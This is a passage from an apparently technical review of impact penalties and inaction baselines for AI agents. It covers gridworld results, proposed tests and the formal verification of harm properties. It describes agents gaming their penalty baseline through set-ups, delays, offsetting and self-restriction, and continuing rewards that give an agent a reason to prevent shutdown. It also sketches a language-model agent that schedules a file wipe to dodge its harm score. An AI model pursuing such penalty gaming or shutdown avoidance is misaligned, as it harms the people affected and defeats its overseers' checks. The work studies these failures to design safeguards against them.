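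These results come from a different kind of agent and confirm the earlier ones on offsetting and interference, though the vase world is borrowed from Krakovna and colleagues. They also show that truncation leaves the off switch unprotected under the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues could not test this because their way of computing rollouts didn't work in the off-switch world.

Krakovna and colleagues report that every agent with the starting-state baseline left the off switch alone, while Turner and colleagues report that theirs disabled it. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. In Turner and colleagues' version, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished. Their starting-state agent disabled the switch at the weight they had set, 0.67, but left it alone at weights above 1. Krakovna and colleagues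 chose the weight with the best hidden score, which would favour one heavy enough to keep the agent from finishing, so their agents may have passed because the penalty had made them passive.

### Rewarding future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested the method that rewards an agent for keeping possible future goals within reach, both with and without an initial inaction baseline. They compared it with a reward for being able to return to the starting state ("reversibility"). They chose the highest weight at which the agent still completed its task, which doesn't require a hidden score. For neural-network agents, they accepted 90% of the full reward.

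The vase in these experiments stands on the shortest path to the goal, not on a conveyor belt. In both coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins and can do so faster by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of bad events per episode: interference in the sushi world and side effects in the others.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
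|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the largest world, the exact method ran out of memory, so the researchers could use only the network, which approximates the value of each future goal. The baseline removed the interference completely with the exact method and almost completely with the network. It made no difference in the other worlds, where nothing changes unless the agent acts.

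These agents estimated the outcome of doing nothing from their own experience, and assumed that the world stayed still wherever they had not yet tried doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues report similar results with an exact model. The experiments did not test offsetting, because no world had a vase on a belt. Nobody ran the open front door example, which the paper uses to argue against the stepwise baseline, as an experiment.

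### Larger worlds with learned values

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. SafeLife adds an agent that moves through the grid and creates or destroys cells. The first agents trained on it did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents there with an attainable utility penalty. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and a hidden score measured how much it had disturbed the green cells. The penalty compared each action with a noop on a single auxiliary reward function, without rollouts, so the agent never needed a simulator. To get the auxiliary reward, the researchers let the agent explore at random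 for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the grid into one number. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward each action made attainable. The agent then trained on its task with the penalty for another 3.9 million steps.

In the easiest building task, the penalized agent caused 28% of the side effects that an unpenalized agent did. In a second set of runs with the same task and settings, the figure was just over half, so the result seems to depend a good deal on which levels the agent trains on. The penalized agent caused 63% of the unpenalized agent's side effects in a building task with more green cells, and about three quarters in the task of removing red cells. In the hardest task, where yellow cells appear at random, it caused 39% and earned 11% more reward.

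The researchers also trained an agent with a simple starting-state penalty, which counts the cells that differ from their initial values. It disturbed fewer green cells than the attainable utility agent in two of the three tasks without random cells, though it earned less reward. In the task with random cells, it usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. As with the sushi, the starting-state baseline did badly when the world changed by itself.

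SafeLife can't show whether the stepwise penalty led to gaming, because its hidden score is also a distance from a baseline. The score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. An agent that pushed the green cells back towards that state would get a better score, even if doing so destroyed something worth keeping.

### What later work took from the experiments

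In 2025, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still used the stepwise baseline, for agents that walk to a goal among large water vats, some of which hold a trapped person. An agent can smash a vat to clear its path or to free somebody. In one layout, an agent with only the task reward smashed the vat in its way, incidentally freeing the person, in 98.7% of the final training episodes. With a truncated stepwise penalty for side effects, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Breaking the vat counts as harm, but leaving the person trapped does not, because the person would also stay trapped if the agent did nothing. Adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation brought the rescue rate back to 99.8%.

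The paper doesn't compare baselines, and its worlds would not distinguish them well. Only the agent moves, so it has nothing to interfere with, and nobody can repair a smashed vat.

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tests whether agents built on language models game a baseline, though there are tests of related problems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. It compares an agent's actions with what the user authorized, rather than with what would have happened without the agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes three older tests, none of which gives an agent a harm score to lower. ToolEmu simulates an agent's tools so that risky actions can do no damage, R-Judge tests whether a model recognises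 a risky course of action, and AgentHarm measures how readily agents carry out harmful tasks.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents, with a cautious action such as doing nothing as the baseline, but they use it to let weaker overseers restrain a stronger agent. One obstacle to a direct test may be that inaction is hard to define for such agents. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out that the agents' actions are often implicit in the text they produce, so even the set of possible actions is unclear.

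### Why the stepwise baseline's good record means little

In the 2018 comparison, relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline were among the designs that did best overall. The full design of Turner and colleagues, also stepwise, passed all their tests. But the vase, sushi and box worlds were suited to exposing the faults of the other two baselines and of unreachability. The agents in both sets of gridworlds could only move in four directions or stand still. They had no dangerous process to start and then tend, no way to lock one of their own moves, and no helper to build, so the tests could not have caught an agent using any of these set-ups.

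The agents in these comparisons also had exact predictions of what would follow a noop, so the results don't show how a baseline behaves when those predictions are wrong, or when an agent can benefit from the errors.

### The missing test

A test for set-ups could use the pressure vessel in the storeroom, with a few rules added to make the best policy easy to work out. An episode lasts 60 steps, and the agent can charge the vessel only on the first. It receives a reward of 3 for each venting, up to 20 times. Venting outdoors or shutting the vessel down reduces the reward by 1, and each step before the last rewarded venting reduces it by 0.1. The 12-step countdown and the damage from venting indoors stay the same. The penalty is the truncated loss of stock, with $\beta=1$ and no discounting.

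A second world would test delegation. The agent earns 3 for getting a crate across a room that contains a lamp worth 8. Carrying the crate carelessly costs nothing but breaks the lamp at once, while carrying it carefully costs 1. For 0.5, the agent can instead start a machine that moves the crate and knocks over the lamp 12 steps later. With the penalty again set at the truncated loss, the best policies are:

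| Penalty | Vessel | Crate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Vents indoors at once | Carries it carelessly |
| Starting-state or initial inaction | Vents outdoors, then shuts the vessel down | Carries it carefully |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | Waits 11 steps, then vents indoors | Starts the machine |
| Stepwise, 10-step rollouts | Waits 1 step, then vents indoors | Starts the machine |
| Stepwise, complete rollouts | Leaves the vessel alone | Carries it carefully |

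The sign of gaming is the wait, which loses the agent a little and gains it nothing except a lower penalty. Ruined stock alone would not be a sign, since an agent without a penalty also vents indoors. With rollouts of $h$ steps, the agent should wait $11-h$ steps, for any $h$ up to 11. If the researcher lengthens the rollouts by one step and the agent shortens its wait by one step, it is almost certainly waiting to lower the penalty. The researcher should also repeat the run under complete rollouts with a payment of 6 per venting. The total payment of 120 then outweighs the penalty of 100 for charging the vessel, so the agent should charge it and vent indoors at once.

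Armstrong's corridor would work almost unchanged as a test for self-restriction. With attainable utility and his robot's numbers at $\gamma=0.8$, the robot should stand still if it can't block its southward move. If it can, it should block the move and walk. This should happen under all three baselines without rollouts, as long as the robot can renew the block as it goes. With a penalty for harm to people or objects, the robot should walk to the blue button and never use the block.

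The researcher should first compute the best policy exactly and then train learning agents. If the exact policy games the baseline and a trained agent doesn't, the incentive exists but the agent hasn't learned to exploit it, and a more capable agent might. Because the predicted behaviours differ so much, 20 seeds should be enough. A second round should replace the exact model with a learned one and choose the weight by a rule that doesn't use the hidden score.

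A version for language-model agents could run on a simulated file server that the researcher can restore to any saved state. Doing nothing would mean making no tool call while scheduled jobs continue to run. The researcher tells the agent to free disk space and explains that its score falls with any loss of files relative to doing nothing, judged over the next ten steps. The agent can delete shared files directly, or it can first schedule a job that will wipe the shared folder unless somebody keeps postponing it. The agent games the baseline in the same way as the agent with the vessel if it schedules the job, waits until the wipe falls within the ten steps, and only then starts deleting files.

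## Choosing a baseline that resists gaming

Neither inaction baseline passes every check. The initial inaction baseline gives the robot a reason to put the vase back on the belt, and the stepwise baseline lets the agent with the pressure vessel ruin the stock without raising its score. Researchers have proposed several repairs, most of which need extra information, such as what the finished task looks like, how to stop safely, or what people would have done without the agent.

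### Paying for as long as the task stays done

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend the initial inaction baseline and deal with unwanted offsetting through the task reward. The designer rewards the robot at every step at which the vase is safe, rather than once for lifting it off the belt. They accept that a task reward can't capture everything an agent should avoid, but they think it reasonable to rely on it to specify which effects belong to the task, because that is part of what the agent should do.

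In the vase world, the penalty was 2 per step and 17 steps remained. Suppose the robot now earns $w$ at each step while the rescued vase is whole. Standing still yields a total of $17(w-2)$, and putting the vase back after 4 steps yields $4(w-2)$. The robot therefore leaves the vase alone whenever $w>2$, however long the episode lasts. Spreading the original reward of 50 over the 17 steps gives a $w$ of about 2.9, which is above 2.

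The repair works for a penalty but not for a hard bound, because the honest rescue exceeds the bound however much reward the robot gets for it. A hard bound needs a truncated measure based on people's utility, though the continuing reward still gives the robot a reason to keep the vase safe.

One of Lindner and colleagues' three objections is that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make side effects worthwhile. Suppose the vase can only go in front of a fire door, and blocking the door adds 0.5 to the penalty at each step. With $w=2.9$, the robot still gains 0.4 per step by leaving the vase there. To prevent this, the designer would have to set $w$ between 2 and 2.5 without knowing about the fire door. The objection is much weaker against a truncated measure, which doesn't penalize the rescue. The designer can then set $w$ as low as 0.1, which is too low to make blocking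 the door worthwhile.

They also point out that many tasks have no state that marks completion. For example, a courier agent gets a reward for each parcel it delivers, and there is always another parcel to deliver. The designer could reward the agent at every step for each parcel that stays delivered, but after a thousand deliveries the agent would get a thousand rewards per step.

That strengthens their remaining objection that continued reward gives the agent a reason to prevent shutdown. The robot with $w=2.9$ gains a net 0.9 from every further step, so it loses about 9 if somebody switches it off with 10 steps left. With the one-time reward, it would gain from an early shutdown, since only penalties remain after the rescue. A designer could reduce this incentive by keeping $w$ barely above the penalty, or could give the agent at shutdown the reward it would have earned by standing still,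 as predicted by an inaction rollout. The second option should work for the vase, which stays safe without the robot, but it doesn't help with flood pumps, where the streets stay dry only while the agent keeps working.

### Restarting the baseline after each reward

For designers who can't change the reward in this way, Krakovna has suggested restarting the initial inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. Once the robot has lifted the vase off the belt, the new baseline begins with a safe vase, so putting it back on the belt would count as a deviation. The reward has to be sparse, with nothing given for partial progress. The designer also has to compare inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end, because otherwise the new baseline would include damage already under way.

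Because the agent decides when to collect its reward, it may be able to game the baseline by timing its damage. If the penalty recurs at every step, damage adds to it only until the next reward. The agent therefore has a reason to do its damage shortly before it collects, when the damage adds to the penalty for only a step or two.

Counting the harm only once for each stretch between rewards removes that advantage, but a gain can still cancel a loss within the same stretch. This happens if the robot breaks the lamp and then collects its reward for the vase. If it collects the reward first and then breaks the lamp, the lamp counts in full. Counting the vase and the lamp separately would again prevent the cancelling.

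Restarts can also make set-ups possible again. If the agent earns a reward for charging the pressure vessel, the baseline restarts at a moment when inaction leads to a burst. With complete rollouts, the restart adds a harm of 100, and the agent can then ruin the stock without adding to the harm. But if the agent earns its reward only after shutting the vessel down, the baseline doesn't restart during the job, and the harm is correctly 0 for the careful agent and 80 for the careless one.

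This suggests restarting the baseline only in states where inaction is safe, using the threshold $b$ from the check for set-ups. The agent then gains nothing by collecting a reward in a dangerous state. Any bound should also cover the total harm over all stretches, because with a separate bound of $\varepsilon$ for each, an agent that earns ten rewards could do harm of $10\varepsilon$.

Until the agent reaches the store and earns its reward, it has a reason to close the front door. If it arrives with the door still open, the rollout at the restart counts the broken vase, but after that the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

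### A safe fallback in place of doing nothing

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that for a car on a winding road, following the road would be a better default than inaction. Spilled coffee would then count as damage, because the car in the baseline doesn't crash. They add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy that is known to be safe, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

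In the pressure vessel example, a good fallback lets even a stepwise baseline distinguish the careless agent from the careful one. Suppose the fallback is to shut the vessel down, and let $B_f(s)$ be the final utility if the fallback takes over in state $s$. Charging the vessel leaves $B_f$ at 100, because the fallback would shut it down in time, so the harm is 0. Each venting into the storeroom then lowers $B_f$ by 4. The careless agent's total harm is 80, and the careful agent's is 0. The accounting identity holds for any fixed fallback, with $B_f$ in place of $B$.

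A fallback can also preserve desirable offsetting. Suppose the fallback for the shopping trip is to go back and shut the door. Opening the door counts as harmless, because under the fallback the agent would shut it before the wind breaks the vase. As the agent walks away, one step takes it too far to get back in time. That step counts as the full harm, so the agent has a reason to close the door before it leaves.

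Set-ups are still possible, but only in states where the fallback also fails. For example, an agent that breaks the charged vessel's shutdown valve incurs a harm of 100, and can then ruin the stock without incurring more. Such states should be rarer than states where inaction fails, and we can look for them by running the check for set-ups with $B_f$ in place of $B$.

Designers can easily choose a fallback that does too much. If the fallback in the sushi restaurant is an emergency stop that halts the conveyor belt, the customer in the baseline never gets the sushi. Eating it then counts as a deviation from the baseline, so the agent again has a reason to take the dish away. If the fallback rescues vases, a robot that walks past an endangered vase counts as doing harm. A good candidate is whatever procedure the operators already use to take the machine out of service, such as pulling over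 or handing control to a person. The operators have already had to think about its safety, and it normally doesn't interfere with what other people are doing.

### Letting the rollout follow the agent's own policy

If the agent keeps following its own policy in the rollouts, the vessel's careful operator gets credit for being able to finish, but the same harm can be counted at several steps. To avoid this, the designer can calculate the harm only once, at the start of the episode, by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with an inaction rollout. Krakovna suggested this to make the initial inaction baseline easier to train with. In a version that takes less computation, a program draws a random number $N$, runs both policies for $N$ steps, and compares the resulting states.

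The single comparison gives 80 for the careless agent and 0 for the careful one. It shares the strengths of the initial inaction baseline and also its weakness, since a robot that plans to return the vase still gets a smaller average deviation. It also needs a complete world model. Because the penalty depends on the whole policy, the designer has to recalculate it whenever training changes the policy.

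The baseline rollout has to follow a policy that the agent's intentions don't influence. Using the agent's own policy in both rollouts, so that the baseline is one noop followed by the agent's usual behaviour, would hide almost any damage the agent is determined to do. If the careless agent waits one step before charging the vessel, it still ruins 80 units of stock. Both rollouts then end with 20 units, so the harm of charging comes out as 0.

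### Protecting the consequences of the goal

Lindner and colleagues sketch a rule that would forbid unwanted offsetting but allow the wanted kind. It requires a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The designer marks the goal state in the graph. The agent must not interfere with the variables that the goal state directly causes, but it may undo anything else. The robot must leave the vase whole, because the vase is whole as a result of leaving the belt. The agent may close the front door, because reaching the store didn't cause the door to be open. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the rule to tasks that have no goal state.

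The rule depends on someone drawing the graph correctly, and it has the same faults as sorting effects by their relation to the task. It would protect the water in the neighbour's garden, which is there because the cellar is dry, and it would let the agent remove the bridge that the villagers rely on.

How the designer enforces the rule also matters. The designer could give the protected variables the same values in the baseline as in the actual world, so that they never count as deviations. An agent could exploit this by causing damage in the course of achieving its goal. If it sets the rescued vase down on top of the lamp, the broken lamp is a consequence of the rescue and doesn't count. Alternatively, the designer could forbid the agent from changing protected variables once it has finished. The damage then still counts, but the agent also can't move the vase to a safer shelf. This second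 method seems better because its failures only make the agent less useful.

### Comparing with a world that never had the agent

Inaction can also mean that the agent never turned on. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) makes this precise by sending the AI's start signal through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. The baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given $\neg X$, where the AI stayed off. It doesn't matter that $\neg X$ is very unlikely, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is.

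To compare the two cases, they describe each world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest difference in probability for any such description:

$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|$$

A powerful AI that reorganised the world would disturb many of these facts at once. The baseline is a world the AI never entered, so nothing the AI sets up can change it.

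But if the signal failed, the designers would probably notice and try again, so the baseline would contain the same AI switched on a little later. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and suggest possible fixes without working them out. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box, mainly to keep people from seeing whether it is running, because their reactions to an active AI would otherwise count as part of its impact.

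#### Keeping the wanted result in both worlds

A penalty on all impact would also penalize success. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by assuming the success in both worlds. In their example, an AI gives stock market advice, and the owners later announce that the advice was good (event $A$). The penalty compares the world given $X$ and $A$ with the world given $\neg X$ and $A$, in which the owners followed a random tip and were lucky. It therefore doesn't count getting rich as a deviation, but it still counts anything else the AI does. The method requires that $A$ could reasonably happen without the AI. In their case with a thousand stocks, a random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best.

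The same idea would remove the robot's reason to put the vase back. The baseline would be a world where the robot stayed off and the vase survived anyway, perhaps because a passer-by picked it up. The saved vase matches that baseline, but a broken lamp doesn't. In the toy world the vase never survives without the robot, so the comparison would be undefined unless the designer gave the belt a small chance of stopping by itself.

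#### Probabilities or single histories

Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities because small causes can have large, unpredictable effects. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and he votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Suppose each candidate would win half the time whatever the AI serves. Comparing probabilities would then show no difference, but comparing one actual history with one baseline history could show a different winner about half the time.

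Lindner and colleagues favour probabilities for the same reason, though in 2021 they knew of no method that used them. Krakovna and colleagues argue against averages using the example of a visitor who sometimes knocks over a vase.

Both arguments seem right about their own examples. A world model can predict whether a particular visitor will walk in, but not how a breakfast will affect an election. A designer could therefore match individual cases on events the model can predict and average over the rest. As the model improves, the designer could match on more events.

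#### What people would have done instead

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also compares an agent with a world in which nobody deployed it. It adds a separate transition matrix for that world to the usual Markov decision process, and this matrix includes whatever people go on doing. That makes a large difference in some of the cases where an inaction baseline fails. Without the agent, the car it takes over at speed would still have a human driver, and a town would still have staff to run its flood pumps.

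In their example, a grid whose squares differ in value to people, the value without an agent is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from what people have already done and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An agent that achieved 5 would look harmless compared with the starting state, even though people would have done better without it.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe but don't propose a penalty. Their scale runs from the no-agent value down to the "orthogonal value", which is what people could expect if events were unrelated to their preferences (0 in the grid). Performance is $\eta$-catastrophic if it loses at least a share $\eta$ of the distance between the two, so with $\eta=0.5$ the threshold in the grid is 3.9. Someone writing a harm property could use the same scale to choose the margin $\varepsilon$, and 1% of the distance would be 0.078. However, their values are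 averages of total value, so a bound on them would allow netting.

A never-deployed baseline can miss harm that several agents cause together. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that AIs with a low impact individually could have a large impact together. If twenty agents may each ruin 5 units of stock, they can ruin all 100 without any exceeding its margin. If two agents would each break the same lamp, comparing each with a world that lacks only that agent shows no harm from either. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, which they call a patch. A baseline without any of the agents would show the total damage, but the designer would still have to divide it among them.

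### What people expected the agent to do

Rohin Shah has suggested that people judge impact against what they expected. People expect other drivers to drive normally, so by that standard normal driving has almost no impact, while passing out at the wheel has a large one. Under the stepwise baseline, every driver on a road has a huge impact by not falling unconscious.

Krakovna replied that inaction could mean the other driver never left the garage. Shah answered that the roads would then always be empty in the baseline, so everyone would constantly feel the impact of being unable to drive at 120 miles per hour. He also asked when inaction should begin for a person, whose life has no natural starting point as a training episode does.

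Krakovna objects to using expectations because they are also counterfactual and are harder to obtain. People would have to report them, and one person can have conflicting expectations, as when someone's behaviour surprises us but we feel we should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that he had no clear way to turn the idea into code. He had offered it as an account of what feels impactful to people, not as a baseline for a penalty.

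An agent optimised against a baseline based on people's expectations could also change those expectations. If a delivery robot damages one parcel in ten for long enough, customers come to expect damaged parcels, and the measured harm falls to zero. To prevent this, the designer would have to record people's expectations before deployment. The recorded expectations would then amount to a description of how the agent should behave, which can serve as a fallback policy.

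### The designs compared

The table shows whether each design removes the incentive for a kind of gaming and whether it still gives the agent a reason to do wanted offsetting. Entries marked † follow from the reasoning above, and the others are based on a source.

| Design | Removes interference | Removes unwanted offsetting | Preserves wanted offsetting | Removes set-ups | Removes self-restriction |
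|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts, for comparison | Yes | Yes | No | No† | Depends on measure |
| Initial inaction, continuing task reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | If inaction is safe at the start† | Depends on measure |
| Initial inaction, restarted at each reward | Yes† | Yes | Until the next reward† | If restarts happen only in safe states† | Depends on measure† |
| Safe fallback, applied stepwise | If the fallback leaves other events alone† | Yes† | If the fallback would undo the effect† | Except where the fallback fails† | Depends on measure† |
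| Agent's policy against inaction, compared once | Yes† | No† | Yes† | If inaction is safe at the start† | Depends on measure† |
| Causal rule, with initial inaction | Yes† | For tasks with a goal state | Yes | If inaction is safe at the start† | Depends on measure† |
| Agent never deployed | Yes† | If both worlds include the wanted result† | Yes† | Yes† | Yes, with a measure of facts about the world† |
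| What people expected | If people expect the agent not to interfere† | Yes† | Yes† | If the designer records expectations beforehand† | Depends on measure† |

The last column barely varies because, as Armstrong argued, self-restriction comes from the deviation measure, not the baseline. Most of the other entries have a dagger. Nobody seems to have tested these designs on trained agents, except for the plain inaction baselines.

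### Why a fixed baseline drifts

A baseline that the designer fixes before deployment resists set-ups because it doesn't depend on anything the agent does. But it also can't incorporate what people learn during deployment, so its prediction gradually becomes less accurate.

Part of the trouble is that the model's prediction of the world without the agent can be wrong, and no data can correct it because nobody can observe that world. Suppose the error in the baseline's value changes each year by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the margin $\varepsilon$ is 3. After one year, a harmless agent fails the bound about once in 700 cases. After 25 years, the error has a standard deviation of 5, so a harmless agent fails 27% of the time, and an agent that has done 6 units of harm has the same 27% chance of passing. The stepwise baseline avoids this accumulation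 because it starts from the observed state at every step, so it can be wrong only about what happens next.

Even a perfect model wouldn't prevent the other kind of drift, in which the actual world and the baseline really do diverge. If an agent makes a town better off by 2 units each year, then after ten years it can do 20 units of damage and still leave the town no worse off than in the baseline. By then people rely on the improvements, and losing them would hurt. Counting harm separately for each person helps only partly, since an agent can also benefit one person for years and then do that person as much damage without it counting as harm.

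Designers can correct a fixed baseline with facts that the agent couldn't have influenced. If a drought strikes, they can recalculate the baseline with the actual rainfall, so that the agent doesn't appear to have caused the drought losses. They can also compare outcomes with those in a similar town that has no agent. The first method fails if the agent can affect the rainfall records, and the second fails if it can affect the other town.

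Another option is to restart the baseline on dates that people choose in advance, so that the comparison never covers more than a year. But a separate bound for each year would allow 3 units of harm every year, and a bound on the total would accumulate the same error as before. Each restart also includes the effects of the agent's past actions in the baseline. If the town has dismissed its pump staff during the year, it will flood if the agent does nothing after the restart. The rule of restarting only in safe states would require the town to have replacement staff ready before the restart.

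### A trade-off without an impossibility proof

Krakovna has called it an open question whether any baseline can meet all these requirements at once, and nobody appears to have proved that none can.

However, the same trade-off recurs. If the baseline includes the agent's past actions, the agent can prepare it in advance and has no reason to repair earlier damage. If it excludes them, the agent may have a reason to undo its successes, and the baseline grows less comparable to the actual world over time. The only negative result is narrow. It shows that measures using only changes in $B$, the outcome of inaction, can't distinguish repair from an unrelated good deed.

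The designs that do better use information that $B$ doesn't contain and that someone has to supply. For a short task that begins in a safe state, the best choice is probably initial inaction, combined with a truncated measure that counts people or objects separately and an explicit requirement that the task's result still hold at the end. When the agent has to stay in control to prevent an accident, a fallback policy is worth the effort of writing. For a deployment that lasts years, the world without the agent is the more meaningful comparison, as long as people regularly check it against something they can observe.

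## Verifying the property when the model and the policy are known

Once a designer has chosen a baseline, a program can check a policy against it. This is easiest when the model of the world is finite, the policy is fixed, and everybody agrees on what the noop does. A verifier can then compute exact answers, though they depend on how the designer wrote the property.

### Running two copies of the model

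Most properties that verifiers check, such as "the robot never breaks a vase", are true or false of a single run. Checking a harm property also takes a second run, to show whether the vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs a hyperproperty. The standard examples come from security. To show that a program doesn't leak a password, a verifier compares runs with different passwords and checks that an outsider can't tell them apart.

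The usual method is self-composition, which *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) applies to Markov chains. A Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain once the policy is fixed. The verifier builds a model whose states are pairs $(s,s^*)$, with $s$ for the actual world and $s^*$ for the baseline. Both copies begin in the starting state, and at each step the first follows the policy while the second takes the noop. The verifier can then treat "the baseline ends at most $\varepsilon$ better than the actual world" as an ordinary property of a single run of the paired model.

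This check becomes impractical for large models because the number of pairs is the square of the number of states. In the pressure vessel example, the stock takes 26 values and the vessel has 15 conditions (uncharged, shut down, burst, or charged with 1 to 12 steps left). That makes 390 states and 152,100 pairs, which a computer can check easily. But a model with 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs.

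### Matching the chance events

In Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's construction the two copies are independent, so chance events in one don't affect the other. This gives wrong answers for harm, because the verifier in effect compares each patient with a different patient. In the example from Richens and colleagues, two treatments each leave 80% of patients alive, and half would have lived untreated. With independent copies, the probability that the untreated patient lives and the treated one dies is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$ for both treatments, although treatment 1 kills nobody. A doctor who gives no treatment gets a harm of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$.

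The two copies therefore have to share their chance events. This is easy if the model is a function $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t)$ with explicit noise $u_t$, because the verifier can feed the same noise to both copies. But a Markov decision process contains only probabilities, and many different functions produce the same probabilities. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) explains that these functions can give different answers about what would have happened. The survival rates alone are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment.

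Lally and colleagues derive formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any compatible function allows. These bounds are often too wide to be useful, so the researchers add two assumptions. Counterfactual stability requires the outcome to stay as observed unless changing the action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Counterfactual monotonicity requires that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual world, and that a possible outcome that didn't occur never becomes more likely there.

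Stability can hide harm if the model is too coarse. Suppose the state records only whether the patient is alive. Death is more likely without treatment than with either treatment, so stability implies that everyone who died under treatment would also have died without it. Both treatments then have a harm of 0, which is wrong for treatment 2. If the model has separate states for dying of the disease and dying of the drug, the two assumptions give 0 for treatment 1 and a range from 0 to 0.1 for treatment 2. The true value for treatment 2 is 0.1, so a verifier that reports the upper end is correct for both treatments. Anyone who relies on such assumptions should check that the model records causes of damage separately.

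The verifier can skip the pairing if the property concerns only averages. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) note in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* that once the policies are fixed, the verifier can compute each probability in a comparison separately on the original model. This saves a lot of computation, but it gives only the difference in expected utility between an action and the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so it does not determine the expected harm itself.

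### What the computation costs

*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) defines a logic that can express both inaction baselines. The logic has an operator for the probability that something would have happened if the agent had switched to another policy $t$ steps ago. If the other policy is to do nothing, switching one step ago gives the stepwise baseline, and switching at the start gives the initial inaction baseline. Formulas can also cover steps after the observed run ends, as an inaction rollout does. Kazemi and Paoletti evaluate their formulas by sampling under one assumed causal model, so their results are estimates with a margin of error. They leave exact procedures to future work.

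Exact methods exist for other logics. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) presents an algorithm for formulas that nest counterfactuals and statements about time in any order. The computation it requires grows as a tower of exponents with the depth of nesting. A harm property needs only one level of counterfactual, so it avoids the growth caused by deeper nesting.

Searching over policies is much harder than checking one. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, consider whether a car makes an accident more likely by entering the opposite lane when another car is approaching. They compare two policies that differ only in that action, much as the stepwise baseline does. They prove that no algorithm can decide every formula in their logic, and offer one method that can prove some formulas and another that can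 refute some. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) shows that a similar problem is decidable if policies can't use memory or randomness.

Simple comparisons are an exception. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time method for checking whether some policy makes one probability exceed another. A designer could add a copy of the model in which only the noop is available, then use the method to check whether any policy makes the probability of a burst at least 0.1 higher than it is under inaction.

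| Question | What the verifier does | Cost in the size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| How much does one policy lose on average against inaction? | Evaluates the model twice | Polynomial |
| In which runs does one policy do harm? | Pairs the runs | Polynomial, with up to the square of the number of states |
| Can any policy raise the chance of a given catastrophe by more than a margin? | Compares two probabilities over all policies | Polynomial |
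| Does an arbitrary relation between runs hold for all policies? | Searches over policies and pairs their runs | Undecidable in general |

Fixing the length of the episode also helps. If the state includes the time, the model never returns to an earlier state. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) cites a result by Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner that checking HyperLTL, a widely used logic for hyperproperties, takes far less computation on such models. Otherwise designers may have to use bounded tools. According to *OmegaHyper* (2026), these tools often find violations up to a maximum length but cannot in general prove that there are none.

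### Comparing the two inaction baselines

The first check calculates harm under both inaction baselines and looks for runs where they disagree. The verifier begins with a table of what inaction leads to. Let $u(s)$ be the utility of state $s$, and let $B_k(s)$ be the expected utility after $k$ steps of inaction from $s$. Then

$$B_0(s)=u(s),\qquad B_k(s)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\text{noop})\,B_{k-1}(s')$$

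One pass through this recursion gives the rollouts from every state at once, so the stepwise baseline doesn't need a new simulation for each action. The procedure is:

1. Fill in the table for every $k$ up to the length of the rollouts.
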